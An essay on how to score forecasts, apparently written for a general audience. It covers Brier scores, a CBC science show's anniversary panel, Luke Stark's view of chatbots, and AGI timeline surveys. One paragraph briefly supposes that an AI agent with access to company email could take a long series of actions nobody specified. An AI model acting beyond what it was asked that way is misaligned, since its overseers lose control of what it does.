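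A probability shows how confident the forecaster was. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it a 99 per cent chance has much more to explain than someone who gave it 55 per cent. Probabilities also allow forecasts to be scored. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and a person who says 50 per cent every time gets 0.25.

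In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, recalls giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, so his Brier score for that forecast is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. A single bad score proves little, since things with a 7 per cent chance do sometimes happen. But over a hundred such forecasts, about seven of the events should occur, and a forecaster who sees thirty is probably setting probabilities too low.

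The Zargon premise gives a date, 2025, but no probability, and the event it describes has two parts. A generous judge might give half marks for the robot. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital has a stricter rule for the *State of AI Report*, which makes predictions every autumn for the next twelve months and marks them a year later. Under this rule, which *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) explains, a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them, so the premise of the 2000 show fails.

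Benaich most recently marked two of his predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. Half were only "partly right" even though he made them knowing he would have to mark them a year later, so a fifty-year prediction made on stage is unlikely to have a much clearer result.

### The anniversary panel

CBC recorded the 50th-anniversary show on 7 October 2025 before an audience at the Perimeter Institute, a theoretical physics centre in Waterloo, and released it three days later. The panel included Luke Stark, who studies information and media at Western University, and Ana Luisa Trejos, who works on wearable mechatronics, which combines sensors, motors and control software in devices such as powered braces. No transcript or detailed account of what the panel said about AI has turned up.

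A third panellist, Evan Fraser, directs the Arrell Food Institute. According to the University of Guelph's *Global Food Expert Appears on ‘Quirks and Quarks’ 50th Anniversary Episode*, he discussed how people will grow and eat food in the future, the effect of climate change on agriculture, and technologies such as vertical farming, in which crops grow indoors in stacked layers. The summary includes no dates or figures, though he may well have given some on stage.

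A prediction that vertical farming will become important can't be checked without a date and a measure of importance. A checkable version might give, for example, a 30 per cent chance that vertical farms will grow at least a quarter of the lettuce sold in Canada in 2050. This version leaves out most of what makes the subject interesting, and someone would have to collect the data to check it. That is probably why few people talk this way on the radio, and a panel that did would not suit a birthday celebration.

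### Luke Stark's published views on AI

Other sources report Stark's views on AI, though these may differ from what he said in Waterloo. According to The Impact Project, he does not give a single verdict on AI and wants people to think hard about how it affects their social, political and moral lives. He approaches AI as a historian of communications technology, starting with the telegraph. CIFAR's *Luke Stark* describes his research as covering AI systems designed to interact with humans, including how the organisations that build them understand emotion, intelligence and sentience.

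Stark's best-known idea is that chatbots are a form of animation. He uses the word for any case in which people project life onto an inanimate object, including puppets as well as cartoons. ChatGPT, he wrote, is "far closer to Mickey Mouse than a flesh-and-blood bird". OpenAI had it speak in the first person, with quirks of human personality, and the effect is compelling because the character responds to the user. But in his view ChatGPT has no sense of self, even though it can talk about one well.

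Stark extends this to the warnings from Hinton and Bengio. In *Exploring the impacts of AI on people's lives*, Lowey (2025) reports that Stark sees the worry among so many eminent computer scientists as a sign of how impressive the chatbots' language is. He thinks very clever people have projected a lot onto these systems.

This may well explain why some people believe that a chatbot loves them. It is a weaker reply to Hinton, whose argument about control requires a machine to plan well but not to have a self. Mickey Mouse does nothing unless an animator draws it, but an AI agent with access to a company's email can take a long series of actions that nobody specified. Stark could rightly answer that people build these agents and decide what to connect them to. That makes the companies responsible for what happens, though it doesn't make the agents safe.

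Stark is more persuasive on chatbots as therapists. In a University of Toronto study, outside judges rated written replies from AI as more compassionate than those from ordinary people or trained crisis responders. Stark thinks this is because developers train chatbots to avoid saying the wrong thing. A good therapist sometimes has to make a client uncomfortable, and should eventually tell the client to stop coming. A company that charges $30 a month has an obvious reason not to build a chatbot that does this.

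Researchers could turn that doubt into a forecast and test it by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a human therapist, then counting how many are told within a year that they no longer need help. The compassion study instead measured how a single reply looks to a stranger.

Stark's concern about facial recognition is also partly about the future. Many rules let an organisation collect pictures of faces and then limit what it may do with them. He prefers to limit the collection, because a later government could ignore the rules on use and misuse any pictures already collected. An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't require predicting who will be in power.

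In a 2023 article, Stark called AI a "conjectural science" rather than an empirical one, and said it is about making the world its promoters want. If so, a forecast from the head of an AI company is partly a plan, and people should read it that way. The forecast may still be right, because someone spending billions of dollars to make something happen may know better than most when it will.

### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

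Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Benaich's report of October 2026 ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee objects that the prediction has a date but no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could judge whether it came true. If an AI system in late 2027 could do all of a lawyer's research but could not run a case from start to finish without help, Benaich could defensibly call the prediction right or wrong.

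The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much detail a proper definition needs. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. It asked about a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard stays the same even if professionals improve.

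AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it exists. This rule settles in advance how the question will be decided, but an expert who answers it has to predict both the technology and how reluctant the other panellists will be to agree that AGI exists.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. Asked when they would expect it if it does, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Because these dates apply only within the 80 per cent, the overall chance is about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 per cent by 2065. A news report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore be too strong. The combined figures are rough, because they use medians from two different questions, but they suggest that the experts think AGI more likely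 than not by 2075, when the anniversary panel's fifty years end. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

A forecast with precise numbers can still be hard to check. In the same survey, the institute asked experts how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35 per cent chance that it will rank with electricity as a technology of the century, 24 per cent that it will rank with agriculture, and 11 per cent that it will rank with the rise of humans. Their forecasts had become a little bolder since the summer of 2025. But people in 2040 will probably disagree about whether AI has been more like agriculture than electricity.

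Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a much earlier date for a different milestone. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. An average person would fail the institute's test badly, because hardly anyone outperforms most lawyers at law, let alone most accountants at accounting too. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, since Legg's milestone could arrive in 2027 and the institute's in 2050.

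The record of the 2000 broadcast contains no dated prediction about machine intelligence, but Legg made one at about that time. He wrote on his blog at the end of 2009 that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AI in 2025. He is still giving odds on it, so he evidently does not think it arrived on time. But if it arrives by 2028, his forecast will have been off by at most three years, a remarkably small error for a prediction made more than a quarter of a century ahead.

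### How recent forecasts have turned out

Most forecasters in recent years have made the opposite mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it has. Todd compared dated predictions with about 18 months of results. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem like those with a Millennium Prize, about 28 years after OpenAI published its solution. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It had reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

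Something similar happened during a single survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

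Company leaders' forecasts were fairly accurate, although Stark gives good reason to distrust them. Todd found that the leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

The misses give less reason than their number suggests to think that 2050 is also far too late, because they are not independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasters doubted that the faster pace would last. That one error made them wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue. But they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. The institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and includes a limit on cost, so progress towards it may be much slower than progress on a mathematics test.
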